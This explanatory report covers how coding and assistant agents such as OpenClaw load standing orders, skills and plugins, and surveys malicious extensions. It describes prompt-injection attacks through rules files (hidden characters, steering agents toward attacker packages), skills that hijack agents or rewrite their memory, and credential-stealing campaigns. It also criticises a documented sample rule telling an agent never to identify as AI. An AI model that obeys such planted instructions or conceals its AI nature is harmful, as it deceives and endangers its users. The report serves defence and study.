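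The experiment gives better evidence that agents can interpret the same rule differently. One line in the file required certain operations to check an identifier, so that a repeated request wouldn't take effect twice. Codex applied the rule to parts of the program where the task hadn't asked for it. Its score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% without the file to 67.7% with it, while the other three agents' scores moved by less than 2.5 points. Dhuri considers Codex's interpretation defensible, because the file also included an instruction to choose the strictest interpretation when in doubt. If an owner changes models, the new one may interpret a rule differently, even if the rule worked before.

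According to work by McMillan, cited in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, agents also follow instructions less well as a session goes on. This is a reason to start a fresh session for each Friday report instead of continuing one long conversation. But lapses may go unnoticed, because the file has no built-in way to confirm that the agent followed its rules (*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, 2026).

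Even a small failure rate adds up over a year. Suppose the rule against sending the report outside the company holds in 99% of runs, and each run is independent. The chance of at least one breach in 52 Fridays is 1 − 0.99⁵², or about 41%. That chance of a badly formatted heading would hardly matter, but the same chance of leaking a client list is a good reason to take away the tool.

### Who can change the orders

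The owner can edit AGENTS.md in a text editor or in OpenClaw's control panel. Because everyone who can message the agent shares its authority, a colleague can also ask it to add a standing order to the file, and it may agree. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) says users need to add access controls outside OpenClaw, such as using the messaging platform's permissions to limit who can post in the agent's channel.

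OpenClaw protects the schedule much more carefully than the text. Only a chat sender on the owner list or an administrator using the control panel can manage every job on the Gateway, whoever created it. The harness relies on the sender's authenticated identity and ignores display names. Each permission covers one operation and expires after 60 seconds. For chat senders, the harness also checks the owner list again just before it makes the change. A job the agent creates gets at most the tools the agent had at the time, and the agent can't add more later.

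OpenClaw's guide to the workspace describes no comparable check for AGENTS.md. A colleague with no authority over the team leader's Friday job may still be able to change what it does by asking the agent to edit the file. The team leader can make such changes easier to spot by keeping the workspace under version control. OpenClaw automatically sets up Git, the standard tool for this, in a new workspace if Git is installed on the computer, but someone still has to save versions and compare them.

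The owner can also introduce a bad rule herself by copying an example. In OpenClaw's documentation, a sample standing order for social media posts includes the rule "Never identify as AI in public-facing content". The rule was there in July 2026 and still there in November. The same sample also ends the owner's review of posts after 30 days, so anyone who copies it ends up with an agent that publishes without review and conceals that an AI wrote the posts.

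Managers or lawyers would normally decide whether a company discloses its use of AI. Here, the policy is one line in a list of style tips, between advice on brand voice and advice on metrics. The harness cannot detect that the line is company policy, and AGENTS.md has no approval step where someone might object.

### When the instructions come from a stranger

An OpenClaw owner usually starts with her own workspace, but coding agents often work on projects that other people wrote. When a developer clones a repository, any AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md or editor rules file in it is copied to her computer too. These files help the agent by telling it how to run the tests or which conventions to follow. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), a census of 22,854 public GitHub repositories with at least 1,000 stars each, found instructions for agents in 26.3% of them.

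The harness finds such a file by its name and location, regardless of who wrote it. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven systems, reports that Codex starts at the project's top folder and works down to the folder in use, joining the AGENTS.md files it finds. It reports that OpenCode and Mistral Vibe also load such files from deeper folders when the model reads something nearby. A file the developer has never opened may therefore enter the context halfway through her task.

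The harness loads the stranger's text into the place reserved for the project's instructions. It is reasonable for the model to follow that text, because the developer's own rules would appear in the same place. An email from the same stranger would reach the agent as material to read, but the harness presents the text in AGENTS.md as guidance before anyone has established that the developer agrees with it.

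A harness can use a workspace-trust prompt to ask the user whether she trusts a folder before loading its context files. In Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, the harness loads those files only if she says yes. This is an enforced limit, because text that never enters the context can't influence the model.

But the question concerns the whole folder, and the user may answer it before reading the instructions. If she cloned the project to work on it, she will probably say yes. That answer also covers instructions added by a later update, unless the harness asks again. Unattended runs can bypass the question, as Dhuri's did with an option that skips Gemini CLI's trust check.

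Hermes, another agent in the source-code study, scans each context file for signs of prompt injection and blocks the whole file if it finds any. The scan doesn't depend on the user's patience, but it works only if an attack looks different from an ordinary instruction.

### How often poisoned files succeed

In March 2025 the security company Pillar Security disclosed an attack it called the Rules File Backdoor. It showed that a rules file for Cursor or GitHub Copilot, two AI coding tools, could contain instructions in invisible characters. A person reviewing the file saw only harmless text, while the model also received the hidden instructions, and nothing checked whether the two versions matched.

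By September 2025, *Your AI, My Shell* (2025) had reported tests of 314 attack texts against Cursor in five development scenarios. The attacks succeeded in 66.9% to 84.1% of cases, depending on the scenario. These figures are for Cursor as it was in 2025, so they don't give the odds for a current agent, but they show that models don't usually ignore hostile instructions in a project.

In later work, *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied rules files that developers download from public sites and marketplaces. In their attack, an otherwise useful file also steers the agent towards the attacker's software package instead of a well-known one. If the developer then runs the finished program, she runs the attacker's code. The added text is visible, meaningful prose, so revealing hidden characters wouldn't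 expose it. The missing safeguard is a check of each package against a list the developer has approved.

Wang and colleagues tested the attack on eight agent frameworks and 13 models and reported high success rates. Text they refined on one agent also worked on others. Simpler, hand-written attacks did considerably worse, apparently because the rest of a long rules file diluted them. Existing detectors either missed most of the malicious files or raised too many false alarms, which is a serious problem for any harness that relies on scanning.

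Dhuri's experiment included a much cruder version of the same trick. An ordinary project file recommended an invented package for a job that Python's standard library could do, and the agent added the package in only one run in 45. The contrast suggests that how an instruction is worded and where it appears both matter, though the two studies differ in too many ways to separate these effects. Research by Gloaguen and colleagues, which Voria and colleagues cite, supports the importance of where an instruction appears, since agents used tools named in an instruction file far more often than tools that weren't.

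An agent's unreliable obedience to standing orders does little to protect its user, because an attacker who publishes a poisoned file can profit even if only a fraction of the agents that load it comply. Unreliable obedience can also make the same kind of file inadequate for a safety rule, which the owner needs her agent to follow every time.

A developer might add her own security rules as a defense. *Beyond the Payload* (2026) tested such rules with repositories that contained malicious files. The rules made agents more likely to warn the user but didn't reliably reduce the number of successful attacks.

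The task the user gave the agent mattered more. Agents were less likely to warn about poisoned test files when the user explicitly asked them to run the tests. Attacks succeeded less often when the request was vague, because the agent explored the project more thoroughly and came across the poisoned files. When agents with security rules did give a warning, it often came too late to stop the malicious code from running.

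## What happens when a skill or plugin is added?

A line in AGENTS.md is only an instruction to the model, but a skill or plugin can also put someone else's program on the team leader's computer. For the Friday report, she could install a skill with instructions for building it, or a plugin that gives the agent a tool for fetching the figures. The plugin's code runs much earlier than the skill's and has more power.

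### How the agent finds and reads a skill

To install a skill, OpenClaw by default copies its folder into the agent's workspace. Suppose the team leader picks one with three files:

```
status-report/
  SKILL.md      instructions for building the report
  template.md   headings and column order
  totals.py     a script that adds up the figures
```

At first, the agent's list of skills holds only each skill's name, description and location. Each entry takes up about 97 characters plus the length of those three fields. Twenty skills with 200 characters of text each would take up almost 6,000 characters, or about 1,500 tokens, before the agent had used any of them. If the list exceeds its size limit, the harness cuts descriptions before it leaves out names. The agent can look for a missing skill with a search tool if the owner has enabled one.

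On Friday the model picks status-report and reads SKILL.md in full. The team leader can also choose the skill by typing its name after a dollar sign. Its instructions are to open template.md and then run totals.py. Opening a file, even a script, only adds its text to the context. The skill author's code first runs when the harness executes a command from the model that starts totals.py. That code never runs if the model doesn't pick the skill or adds up the figures without the script.

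If a skill needs extra software, outside code can arrive before the agent has read any of SKILL.md. The skill's author can list the programs it depends on and where to get them, for example from npm or by direct download, and the team leader installs them if she accepts. For a direct download, the author can also supply a checksum, a short code computed from the file's contents, and the harness then refuses any file that doesn't match. This optional checksum protects the team leader if someone swaps the file, but not if the author is dishonest.

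An author can also connect a skill's slash command directly to a tool. When someone types the command, the harness passes the rest of the message to the tool without calling the model.

### When an edited skill takes effect

A background process watches the skill folders for changes. If someone edits SKILL.md during a conversation, the agent can use the new version on its next turn. If the model has already read the old instructions, they stay in the conversation, so its context may contain both versions.

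Changes to scripts are harder to notice. Outside a sandbox, a command reads totals.py from disk each time it runs, so an edit takes effect on the next run, possibly in the middle of a turn. The edit doesn't change the skill's entry in the agent's list. OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions* tells owners to treat skill folders as trusted code and restrict who can modify them.

Teams that share a Gateway can use a skill library in which each save creates a fixed revision, with a checksum that covers scripts as well as instructions. A session keeps its selected revision until someone deliberately attaches or refreshes another. Ordinary skill folders don't have these protections.

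A skill's location also affects whether it can replace other skills. A skill in the agent's own workspace replaces one of the same name that came with OpenClaw, and the harness logs a warning if their contents differ. When the agent works in a different project folder, the harness loads that project's skills too. These can't replace the agent's own skills, but a stranger's repository can add new ones. Plugins in a workspace stay off until the owner enables them.

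### How a plugin loads

A native plugin has a manifest, which describes it, and a module, which contains its code. A simplified plugin for the Friday figures, based on the example in OpenClaw's *Building plugins*, might look like this:

```
Manifest
  id: friday-figures
  tools: fetch_figures
  load at startup: yes

Module
  register:
    add a tool, fetch_figures(week), that returns the week's figures
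```

The team leader gets a warning before installing a plugin from a new source such as npm or a Git repository. A package from ClawHub doesn't trigger this warning, because the maintainers treat ClawHub as a trusted source even though outsiders can publish there.

The maintainers describe the loading sequence in OpenClaw's *Plugin load pipeline and registry*. For this plugin it works as follows:

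1. The Gateway searches its plugin locations and finds the friday-figures folder.
2. It reads the manifest and the package's details.
3. It rejects the plugin if the main file lies outside the plugin's folder, if any user of the computer can write to the folder, or if the files belong to the wrong user account.
4. It checks the owner's settings and decides whether to enable the plugin.
5. It loads the module. The plugin author's code runs here for the first time.
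6. It calls the module's register function, which adds fetch_figures to a central registry.
7. The rest of the Gateway reads the registry and offers the tool to the model.

OpenClaw's *Tool plugins* explains that the Gateway must read the manifest before it imports any of the plugin's code, so it can display the plugin, check its settings and tell which tools belong to it without running any of that code. This protection ends at step 5, because loading a JavaScript module runs it from top to bottom, and an author can include code that runs before the Gateway calls the register function.

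The checks in step 3 help show whether another user could have tampered with the files. They do not examine what the code does, and OpenClaw has no built-in local scan that blocks dangerous plugin code during installation.

OpenClaw uses a plugin's manifest mainly to keep track of which plugin owns which tool. It is not a list of permissions like a phone app's manifest, which the operating system uses to decide whether the app can use the camera, for example. The friday-figures module has to declare fetch_figures, but it can open a file on the disk without declaring anything. If its registration fails, the Gateway removes whatever the plugin had added to the registry, according to OpenClaw's *Plugin internals*. By then the module has already run, and the Gateway can't undo actions such as sending a message or reading a password.

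Besides tools, a plugin can register hooks, routes and services. A hook is a function that the Gateway calls when something happens, such as a message arriving, and some hooks can rewrite text or block a tool call. A route is a web address whose requests the Gateway passes to the plugin. A service is code that keeps running in the background. The Gateway runs all three without the model having to call them. The Friday plugin needs only one tool, so a hook or background service in it would be a reason to ask the author why it is there.

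An owner can inspect a plugin with an OpenClaw command that ordinarily reads only the manifest and stored records. With the runtime option, the command loads the plugin to see what it registers. This runs the plugin's code, so it is a risky way to examine a suspicious plugin.

The skill author's script runs only if the model selects it on a Friday. The plugin's module runs as soon as the installation takes effect, even if nobody ever asks for a report, and again whenever the Gateway starts. The maintainers advise owners to treat installing a plugin as running code. A plugin author can mark the tool as optional, so that OpenClaw loads the plugin only after the owner explicitly allows the tool, but a malicious author has no reason to do this.

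### Which changes need a restart

Most changes to skills and plugins take effect while the Gateway is running. The table combines the rules for skills with those in OpenClaw's *Config hot reload* and assumes the default settings.

| Change | When it takes effect |
|---|---|
| Edit a skill's instructions | On the agent's next turn |
| Edit a skill's script, without a sandbox | The next time a command runs the script |
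| Install, update, enable, disable or remove a plugin | On the running Gateway, without a restart |
| Change a plugin's settings | Automatically, usually by replacing the running plugin |
| Edit the code or manifest of an outside plugin | After someone runs the reload command |
| Update the code of a plugin that ships with OpenClaw | After a Gateway restart |
| Change the Gateway's port or authentication mode | After a restart, which the Gateway performs itself |

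The maintainers' guidance is not fully consistent. *Tool and agent permissions* still tells owners to restart the Gateway after any change to plugin code, which was also the older rule for newly installed plugins.

When the Gateway loads an outside plugin, it copies the plugin's files and works from the copy. Edits to the original files normally have no effect until a reload, but the plugin can still pick up edits to parts it loads only on demand. A running plugin is therefore less likely to change than a skill script, which the computer rereads each time.

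To replace a plugin, the Gateway holds back new agent runs and gives existing work up to 60 seconds to finish. If the new version fails before it takes over, the Gateway tries to restore the old code and settings. The team leader would probably notice only a short delay. As with a failed registration, restoring the old version doesn't reverse anything the new code did while loading.

An owner who wants to keep a system unchanged might turn off automatic reloading. Edits to most settings in the configuration file then wait for a manual restart, but installing or updating a plugin still changes the running Gateway.

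### What the code can reach

A process is a running program with its own memory and operating-system permissions. Native plugins run inside the Gateway's process, without a sandbox, and OpenClaw gives them the same trust as its core code. If the Gateway runs under the team leader's account, the friday-figures plugin can open any file she can. It can also access the credentials the Gateway is using and the Gateway's connections to Slack and email. The maintainers equate a malicious native plugin with arbitrary code execution inside the OpenClaw process, which means the plugin's author can make the process do anything it has permission to do. A bug in a native plugin can also crash the whole Gateway, even if the plugin isn't malicious.

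The official programming interface already gives plugins considerable access. OpenClaw gives plugin tools a function that returns the agent's key for a model provider, which some plugins need. It restricts other functions to plugins from accepted sources. These limits are useful for plugins that stick to the interface, but a hostile plugin can bypass them because it runs in the Gateway's process.

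For the same reason, the limits that the team leader sets for her agent don't confine the plugin. If she leaves fetch_figures off the list of tools for the Friday job, the model can't call it, but the plugin still runs because OpenClaw decides separately whether to load a plugin and whether to offer its tools. Sandboxing the agent's commands doesn't confine the plugin either. A plugin's author can make a tool unavailable in sandboxed sessions or have it run its commands in the sandbox, but this depends on the author choosing to do so.

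Unlike the plugin, the skill's script runs through the agent's command tool, so that tool's limits apply to it. If the team leader removes the command tool, the agent can't run totals.py. If she requires approval for commands, she gets an approval card before the script runs. In a sandbox, the script can reach only what the sandbox contains. Without any of these controls, it has roughly the same access to her files as the plugin, so the skill is safer only if she uses them.

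An owner can use an allowlist to choose which skills appear in the agent's list, but an agent with a command tool can still find a hidden skill's script on the disk and run it. OpenClaw's maintainers warn that the allowlist doesn't restrict what the agent can do at the command line.

Passwords and keys need the same care. Suppose totals.py needs a key for the company's sales database. If the owner stores the key in the skill's settings, the harness adds it to the Gateway process's environment, a set of values that programs can read, and removes it when the agent's run ends. During the run, any plugin in the same process could read the key. The harness doesn't automatically pass the key into a sandbox, so an owner who moves the script into one has to supply the key separately.

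GitLab's *GHSA-ff98-w8hj-qrxf* (2026), a public vulnerability notice dated 3 March, concerns a function that OpenClaw plugins use to run operating-system commands. The notice classes this as part of the trusted plugin boundary, meaning that OpenClaw's design allows plugins to run commands.

Plugins in current versions still run inside the Gateway with full trust. An owner could easily miss this, because the notice lists every version before 2026.2.19 as affected and recommends an upgrade, which might suggest that later versions stop plugins from running commands. The notice's severity score of 5.3 out of 10 also understates what a malicious plugin could do. The score is based on a small effect on the integrity of data and none on its confidentiality, but a malicious plugin could read everything that the Gateway can.

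### The same tool in other formats

In Claude Code and Codex, a plugin is mainly a bundle of parts that the harness already supports. A Claude Code plugin can contain skills, commands, hooks and settings for connecting to Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers, which are separate connector programs. A Codex plugin can also contain skills and MCP connections. Unlike OpenClaw with its native plugins, neither product normally loads the plugin author's code into its own process.

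Their plugins can still run outside code without the model deciding to run it. A Claude Code hook is typically a shell command that the harness starts at a set moment, such as before a file edit. The command runs as a separate program but has the permissions of the user's account. An owner who reviews such a plugin should read its hooks as carefully as its scripts.

OpenClaw can also install plugins made for Codex, Claude Code or Cursor. It treats them as compatible bundles and picks out the parts it supports, mostly skills, without importing any runtime code. The maintainers therefore consider bundles safer by default than native plugins. Scripts in a bundle's skills still run if the agent starts them.

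When OpenClaw uses Claude Code to run an agent, it usually passes the agent's skills as a temporary Claude Code plugin. Native plugins are less portable because they depend on OpenClaw's programming interface, which the maintainers still call experimental.

The team leader could also get her figures through an MCP server with a single fetch_figures tool. The table compares the options.

| Format | Where outside code runs | When it can first run |
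|---|---|---|
| Native OpenClaw plugin | Inside the Gateway process | When the Gateway loads the module |
| Claude Code or Codex plugin in its own product | In separate programs, such as scripts and local MCP servers | When the harness or the agent starts one |
| The same plugin installed in OpenClaw as a bundle | Mostly in skill scripts | When the agent runs a script |
| Local MCP server | In its own process on the user's computer | When the harness starts the server |
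| Remote MCP server | On the provider's computer | Before the user connects |

A local MCP server runs as a separate process, so it doesn't share the Gateway's memory, and the Gateway can keep running if the server crashes. But if the server runs under the team leader's account, it can still open her files, including OpenClaw's settings files, unless something else confines it.

A remote server can't open those files. It receives only what the agent sends with each call and any login she has given it. But she has to trust the provider, who can change the server's code without changing anything on her computer. For a tool that only fetches figures, a remote server is often a better choice than a native plugin, which would get access to her whole account.

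## What have malicious extensions done in practice?

If the team leader looks for a status-report skill on ClawHub, almost anyone could have uploaded the packages she finds. In early 2026 a publisher needed only a SKILL.md file and a GitHub account at least a week old. Attackers were using the registry by late January, and most of what researchers know about malicious extensions comes from the malicious skills uploaded there. The surveys give no comparable rate for native plugins, which have more access.

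### The ClawHavoc campaign

In late January, the security company Koi (2026) began auditing all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub. It classified 341 as malicious and linked 335 of those to a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. Koi researcher Oren Yomtov did the audit with help from an OpenClaw agent and validated each finding himself.

Each ClawHavoc skill offered something useful, such as a video summariser or a wallet tracker. Its documentation looked professional and included a "Prerequisites" section with instructions to install another program first. For Windows, the program came in a password-protected archive, which antivirus scanners couldn't open. Mac users had to copy an installation command from a text-sharing site.

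The Windows program recorded keystrokes. The Mac program was Atomic Stealer, which criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It collects saved passwords, browser logins, chat sessions, the keys that developers use to log in to other computers, and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet.

The attackers didn't need a flaw in OpenClaw. The skill itself could contain almost no code, and nobody had checked the program its instructions pointed to.

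The disguises show whom the attackers wanted to reach. Koi lists 111 skills posing as cryptocurrency tools, 57 as YouTube tools and 28 as automatic updaters, plus 29 with names resembling ClawHub's own. Another 17 promised to connect the agent to Gmail, Google Sheets and similar services, as the team leader might want for her report. These counts are approximate, since Koi's categories add up to 345 skills, ten more than its total for the campaign. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that the attackers also inflated download counts and ratings so that their skills appeared above legitimate ones.

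The six malicious skills outside the campaign were more varied. Three used a fake login tool, and one posing as a weather skill sent OpenClaw's stored credentials to an outside address. The other two were prediction-market tools with what looked like working search code, but the attacker had hidden a backdoor among hundreds of ordinary lines. Running a search opened the backdoor, so testing the skill would have triggered the attack.

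### How the registry responded

ClawHub first responded by letting users report skills. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, added the feature soon after the audit, according to The Hacker News, a security news site. The registry automatically hides a skill once more than three users have reported it. This works only if users notice something wrong, which is hard when a skill quietly copies passwords.

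ClawHub then began scanning published skills with VirusTotal, a malware-checking service, and its own ClawScan, and blocking downloads of those flagged as malicious. But between February and May, Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, found five malicious skills that ClawHub hadn't blocked. One account had published two of them on 17 May, using the same false prerequisite with a new server and a different password stealer. A server from the first wave was still delivering malware more than three months after Koi's disclosure. After Unit 42 reported the five skills, OpenClaw deleted them and banned the accounts that had published them.

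Clearing out the first wave of malicious skills seems to have taken months. On 2 February, VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) identified 314 malicious skills from one account, hightower6eu. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) still found 354 from that account in a copy of the registry from 20 April. ClawHub may already have marked them as malicious, since Unit 42 reports that it removed or marked the skills from the early campaigns. By 15 July, the account's malicious skills were gone. Only 23 of the 627 malicious skills found in the April copy were still identifiable, all labelled malicious or suspicious.

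### Why later counts are higher

When Koi updated its audit on 16 February, ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700 skills, and Koi counted 824 malicious ones. The campaign had spread to about 25 new categories, including fake security scanners. But ClawHub had grown faster than the campaign, so the malicious share fell from about 12% to under 8%.

The highest count comes from another security team, Antiy CERT, which by 5 February had attributed at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, 677 of them to a single account. This is the campaign of nearly 1,200 skills that Jiang and colleagues describe. Growth doesn't explain why Antiy's count is higher than Koi's, because Antiy's is eleven days older. Antiy may have used a broader test or counted re-uploads and new versions separately.

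Several later studies give lower numbers again. *MalSkillBench* (2026) collected 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, of which 607 used a false prerequisite. Help Net Security's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (2026) reports a count by the security company Acronis. These collections probably overlap a good deal, so adding them would count many skills more than once. Even a single count can exaggerate the number of separate attacks, as with the 335 ClawHavoc skills, which were close to one attack published under 335 names.

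### How common are malicious skills?

Published estimates of the share of skills that are unsafe range from 0.16% to more than a third, mainly because researchers counted different things. The highest estimate is from Snyk (2026), whose headline reports 1,467 malicious payloads and prompt injection in 36% of skills, but the body of the report doesn't support either claim.

Snyk scanned 3,984 skills from ClawHub and skills.sh, another registry. It found at least one security flaw, of any severity, in 1,467 of them (36.82%) and a critical flaw in 534 (13.4%). Prompt injection appeared in only 2.6% of the skills on ClawHub, and Snyk's researchers confirmed 76 malicious payloads by hand. The headline figure of 36.82% would therefore overstate prompt injection on ClawHub about fourteenfold, and confirmed malicious payloads about nineteenfold, if used as a measure of either.

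*Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, a second account by Snyk researchers Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, describes the 36.82% as skills with an issue "of another severity level", which could be read as excluding the critical ones. It also reports passwords or keys left in 0.7% of ClawHub's skills, while the first report gives 10.9%.

Many of the flaws are ordinary features that carry some risk. Snyk flags skills that fetch content from untrusted sources because the content could contain an injection. On ClawHub, 17.7% of skills do this. Even a benign status-report skill could be flagged if it reads a public web page.

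An earlier academic scan of skills from a collection of 42,447 reported at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of those scanned. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild* that the scan flagged risky patterns but couldn't distinguish an attack from a developer's mistake or confirm that suspicious code ever ran.

Their own study used a much stricter test. In January 2026 they collected 98,380 skills from two community registries that index public GitHub projects. They searched the instructions and scripts for 14 suspicious patterns, such as collecting passwords or sending data to outside addresses, and found 4,287 candidates. They ran each candidate for up to 60 seconds in an isolated container with fake credentials and recorded what it did. At least one alarm went off for 762 of them. Two researchers reviewed all 762 and confirmed 157 as malicious, meaning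 that the skill did something harmful and its design indicated intent.

That result, 0.16% of the collection, is a lower bound. The researchers examined 413 of the candidates that the process hadn't confirmed and found that 93.2% contained triggers that hadn't activated during the one-minute test. They didn't count these skills as malicious, but the test was too short to show what the skills would do later, so the true number could be well above 157.

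*ClawdPwned*, a 2026 workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, assessed 2,556 ClawHub skills against a standard list of security risks for language models and judged 49 likely to be malicious. One of the 49 helped its user manipulate Reddit votes from several accounts. That harms Reddit more than the person who installs the skill, so a survey covering only data theft might omit it.

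Intent can be hard to judge even when the behaviour is harmful. ESET, another security company, found a group of "debugging helper" skills that tried to open remote-control connections only within the local network, which looked more like laboratory testing than an attack. But the same skills led to a cryptocurrency-mining program and the theft of login keys.

The table gives the main surveys. Where a survey reports only a count, the percentage is that count divided by the number of skills.

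| Survey | Skills examined | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | 2,857 on ClawHub, around 1 February | Malicious | 341 (11.9%) |
| Snyk | 3,984 on ClawHub and skills.sh, early February | Any security flaw | 1,467 (36.8%) |
| Snyk | The same skills | Malicious, confirmed by hand | 76 (1.9%) |
| *ClawdPwned* | 2,556 on ClawHub | Likely malicious | 49 (1.9%) |
| Earlier academic scan | Drawn from 42,447 | Vulnerable | 26.1% |
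| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 in two other registries, January | Malicious when run and reviewed | 157 (0.16%) |
| *From Instructions to Exploits* | 66,157 on ClawHub, 20 April | Malicious when tested and reviewed | 627 (0.9%) |

Koi counted more than four times as many malicious skills as Snyk, although they studied much the same registry within days of each other. Snyk's researchers acknowledge that their count of 76 is too low. Their scanner flagged suspicious downloads in 10.9% of ClawHub's skills, close to the 11.9% that Koi counted as malicious. A suspicious download was the main feature of ClawHavoc, so the two companies may have found many of the same skills and differed mostly in how many they confirmed.

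A single attacker can also raise a registry's percentage of malicious skills by uploading in bulk. Without the ClawHavoc skills, Koi's rate would have been 6 in 2,522, or 0.24%. In the April copy of ClawHub, two accounts had published 88% of the malicious skills, and without those accounts the rate would have been about 0.1%. The percentages are a poor guide to the team leader's own risk, which depends on what she searches for and whether someone has recently flooded that category with malicious skills.

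VirusTotal's later work has a different limit, because it covers only skills that someone submitted for analysis. By February it had analysed just over 3,000 skills, separating careless code from deliberate attacks. By October its series had reached 35,878, according to VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026). People may be more likely to submit a skill that looks suspicious, so the malicious share of these submissions wouldn't give the rate in any registry.

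### Skill names that models invent

The team leader might ask her agent which skill to install instead of searching the registry herself. The agent may recommend one that doesn't exist. *Skills That Don't Exist* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examines how often this happens, because an attacker could publish a malicious skill under a name that models tend to invent. Registries do little to prevent this, since the name is unclaimed and they rarely verify publishers.

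The researchers sent 15,000 prompts to four standalone models and eight agents. They took 5,000 prompts from real questions on developer forums and built the other 10,000 from descriptions of published skills, so each of those had a correct answer. All but one of the systems could search the web, and the prompts allowed any system to give no name if it was unsure. The researchers counted a name as invented only if they couldn't find it in the registries or on GitHub.

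Every system invented names, at rates from 6.5% to 62.0%. The average was 36.0% for the models and 36.9% for the agents. These rates count each different name once, however often a system recommended it, so a rate of 36% doesn't mean that the team leader has a 36% chance of getting a false name. For example, if an agent recommends one real skill 90 times and ten invented ones once each, its rate is 91% (ten of eleven names), but only 10% of its recommendations are false.

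Models repeat some of the names they invent, so an attacker who registered a few of these could expect models to recommend them again. The systems invented 5,669 different names, 410 of which came from more than one system. Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeated its most common invented name about eight times in ten.

Web search didn't solve the problem because many invented names describe real tools or common tasks, and finding the tool doesn't show that a skill of the same name exists. Filters for misspelled names don't help much, since the typical invented name is six character changes away from any real one. When the researchers had models look up real skills before answering, the average rate of invented names fell from 40.8% to 3.2%. Even then, the best system named the right skill only about once in six attempts. Yuan and colleagues want registries to reserve names that models often invent, so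 that strangers can't claim them.

The study measures an opportunity for attackers but doesn't show how often anyone has used it. The ClawHavoc accounts relied on an older technique, registering close misspellings of a real name.

### What the malicious skills were built to do

*MalSkills* (2026) covered about 150,000 skills in seven registries and confirmed 400 as malicious, with at least one in every registry. Most of these (89.8%) were built to steal data.

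Liu and colleagues divide their 157 malicious skills into two main types. "Data Thieves" download and run outside code, usually to collect credentials. "Agent Hijackers" contain instructions meant to override those from the user or the system. The researchers found 110 skills that only ran outside code, 16 that only overrode instructions and 8 that did both.

They treat these as two separate strategies because the techniques appeared together much less often than chance would predict. Part of this pattern may come from how they chose the skills. They included a skill only if it did something malicious, so a skill that lacked one technique was more likely to have the other.

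Snyk's figures seem to contradict this division, but they use a broader definition of prompt injection. All of its 76 confirmed cases contained malicious code, and 91% also used prompt injection. Snyk counts deceptive instructions outside a skill's stated purpose as prompt injection, and its scanner applied that label to a false prerequisite. Liu and colleagues include only attempts to override existing instructions in their second type.

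A single actor produced 85 of the 157 skills (54.1%). Each imitated a different brand, across 15 industries, but all 85 contained the same 26 lines of text. In those lines, the actor promised that the skill would never transmit the user's credentials, but the skill installed code from an outside server. This actor's skills strongly affect any average across the 157.

The harmful part was usually in the prose instructions. Of the problems Liu and colleagues labelled, 84.2% were in SKILL.md and only 8.5% were in scripts, so a reviewer who read only the code would have missed most of them. One skill in their collection, described as a calculator, gave an attacker remote control of the computer. Another secretly copied every message to the attacker but still sent email as promised, so if the team leader used it for her Friday report, the report would still arrive on time.

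A smaller group of skills tried to change the agent itself. *MalSkillBench* describes two that redefined the agent's identity, including one with a helper script that rewrote the agent's prompt. One skill in *ClawdPwned* put an attacker's text into the agent's memory. Deleting such a skill may not be enough, because its changes to the agent's files can remain. Snyk advises users who find a malicious skill to also check SOUL.md and MEMORY.md for changes.

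Unit 42 found two skills that made money without stealing passwords. One was presented as a financial adviser and instructed the agent to recommend products through links that paid the skill's publisher. The publisher could change the products at any time by editing a file on its own server. The other had agents pool cryptocurrency in the operator's wallet. The operator bought a new token cheaply before the agents received any, and could then sell at a profit when outside buyers mistook the agents' activity for real demand. In both cases the agent followed the skill's open instructions, so a check for malware alone could easily have missed the harm.

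More recent attackers have copied popular skills instead of inventing new ones. In November 2026 the security company AIR Security described TrojanPony, a campaign against users of Claude Code and similar agents that began in July. ID.nl's *Honderden nepmodules voor Claude Code installeren wachtwoordsteler op Windows* reports that the attackers copied well-known skills and plugins and added words such as "improved" to their names. The copies mostly worked as expected but also installed a password stealer on Windows. AIR found the malware in 487 public repositories. IT之家's *专盯 AI Skills 的新型攻击肆虐网络，超 480 个开源仓库沦陷* reports that 413 of these were surviving copies of malicious skills and 51 involved a fake version of a video game.

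### Downloads, installs and victims

A ClawHavoc skill harms the team leader only if she installs it, she or her agent then follows the false prerequisite, the stealer runs, and someone uses what it stole. A registry's download count covers only the start of this process.

Even that count is unreliable, because attackers can inflate it and researchers who copy a whole registry may add to it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues saw malicious skills with significant download counts before their removal, and they warn that popularity is not a safe sign of quality. GitHub stars can be inflated too. Five of the TrojanPony repositories had 2,482 stars between them, and AIR's researchers suspect that the attackers inflated the number.

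TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, from August 2026, treats downloads as victims in its headline. The article reports 1.7 million downloads for one family of skills. Zenity (2026), the security company behind the research, says it found dozens of malicious skills and describes what they were designed to do. The attackers added the harmful code only after copying the original skills, so some people may have downloaded a version without it.

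The number of malicious skills is also a poor measure of exposure. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) found that the most popular 10% of ClawHub's skills received 46.93% of all downloads, and that 77.86% of skills had no stars or comments. One popular malicious skill could therefore reach thousands of people, possibly more than hundreds of rarely used ones combined.

There is little public evidence about actual losses. Koi, Snyk and Unit 42 describe what the malicious skills could take or do, but none reports how many computers were infected or how much money was lost. Snyk says it doesn't assume every malicious skill led to a successful attack. Liu and colleagues list ransomware delivered through a skill among real-world incidents, but elsewhere describe the same case as a demonstration by the research team Cato CTRL.

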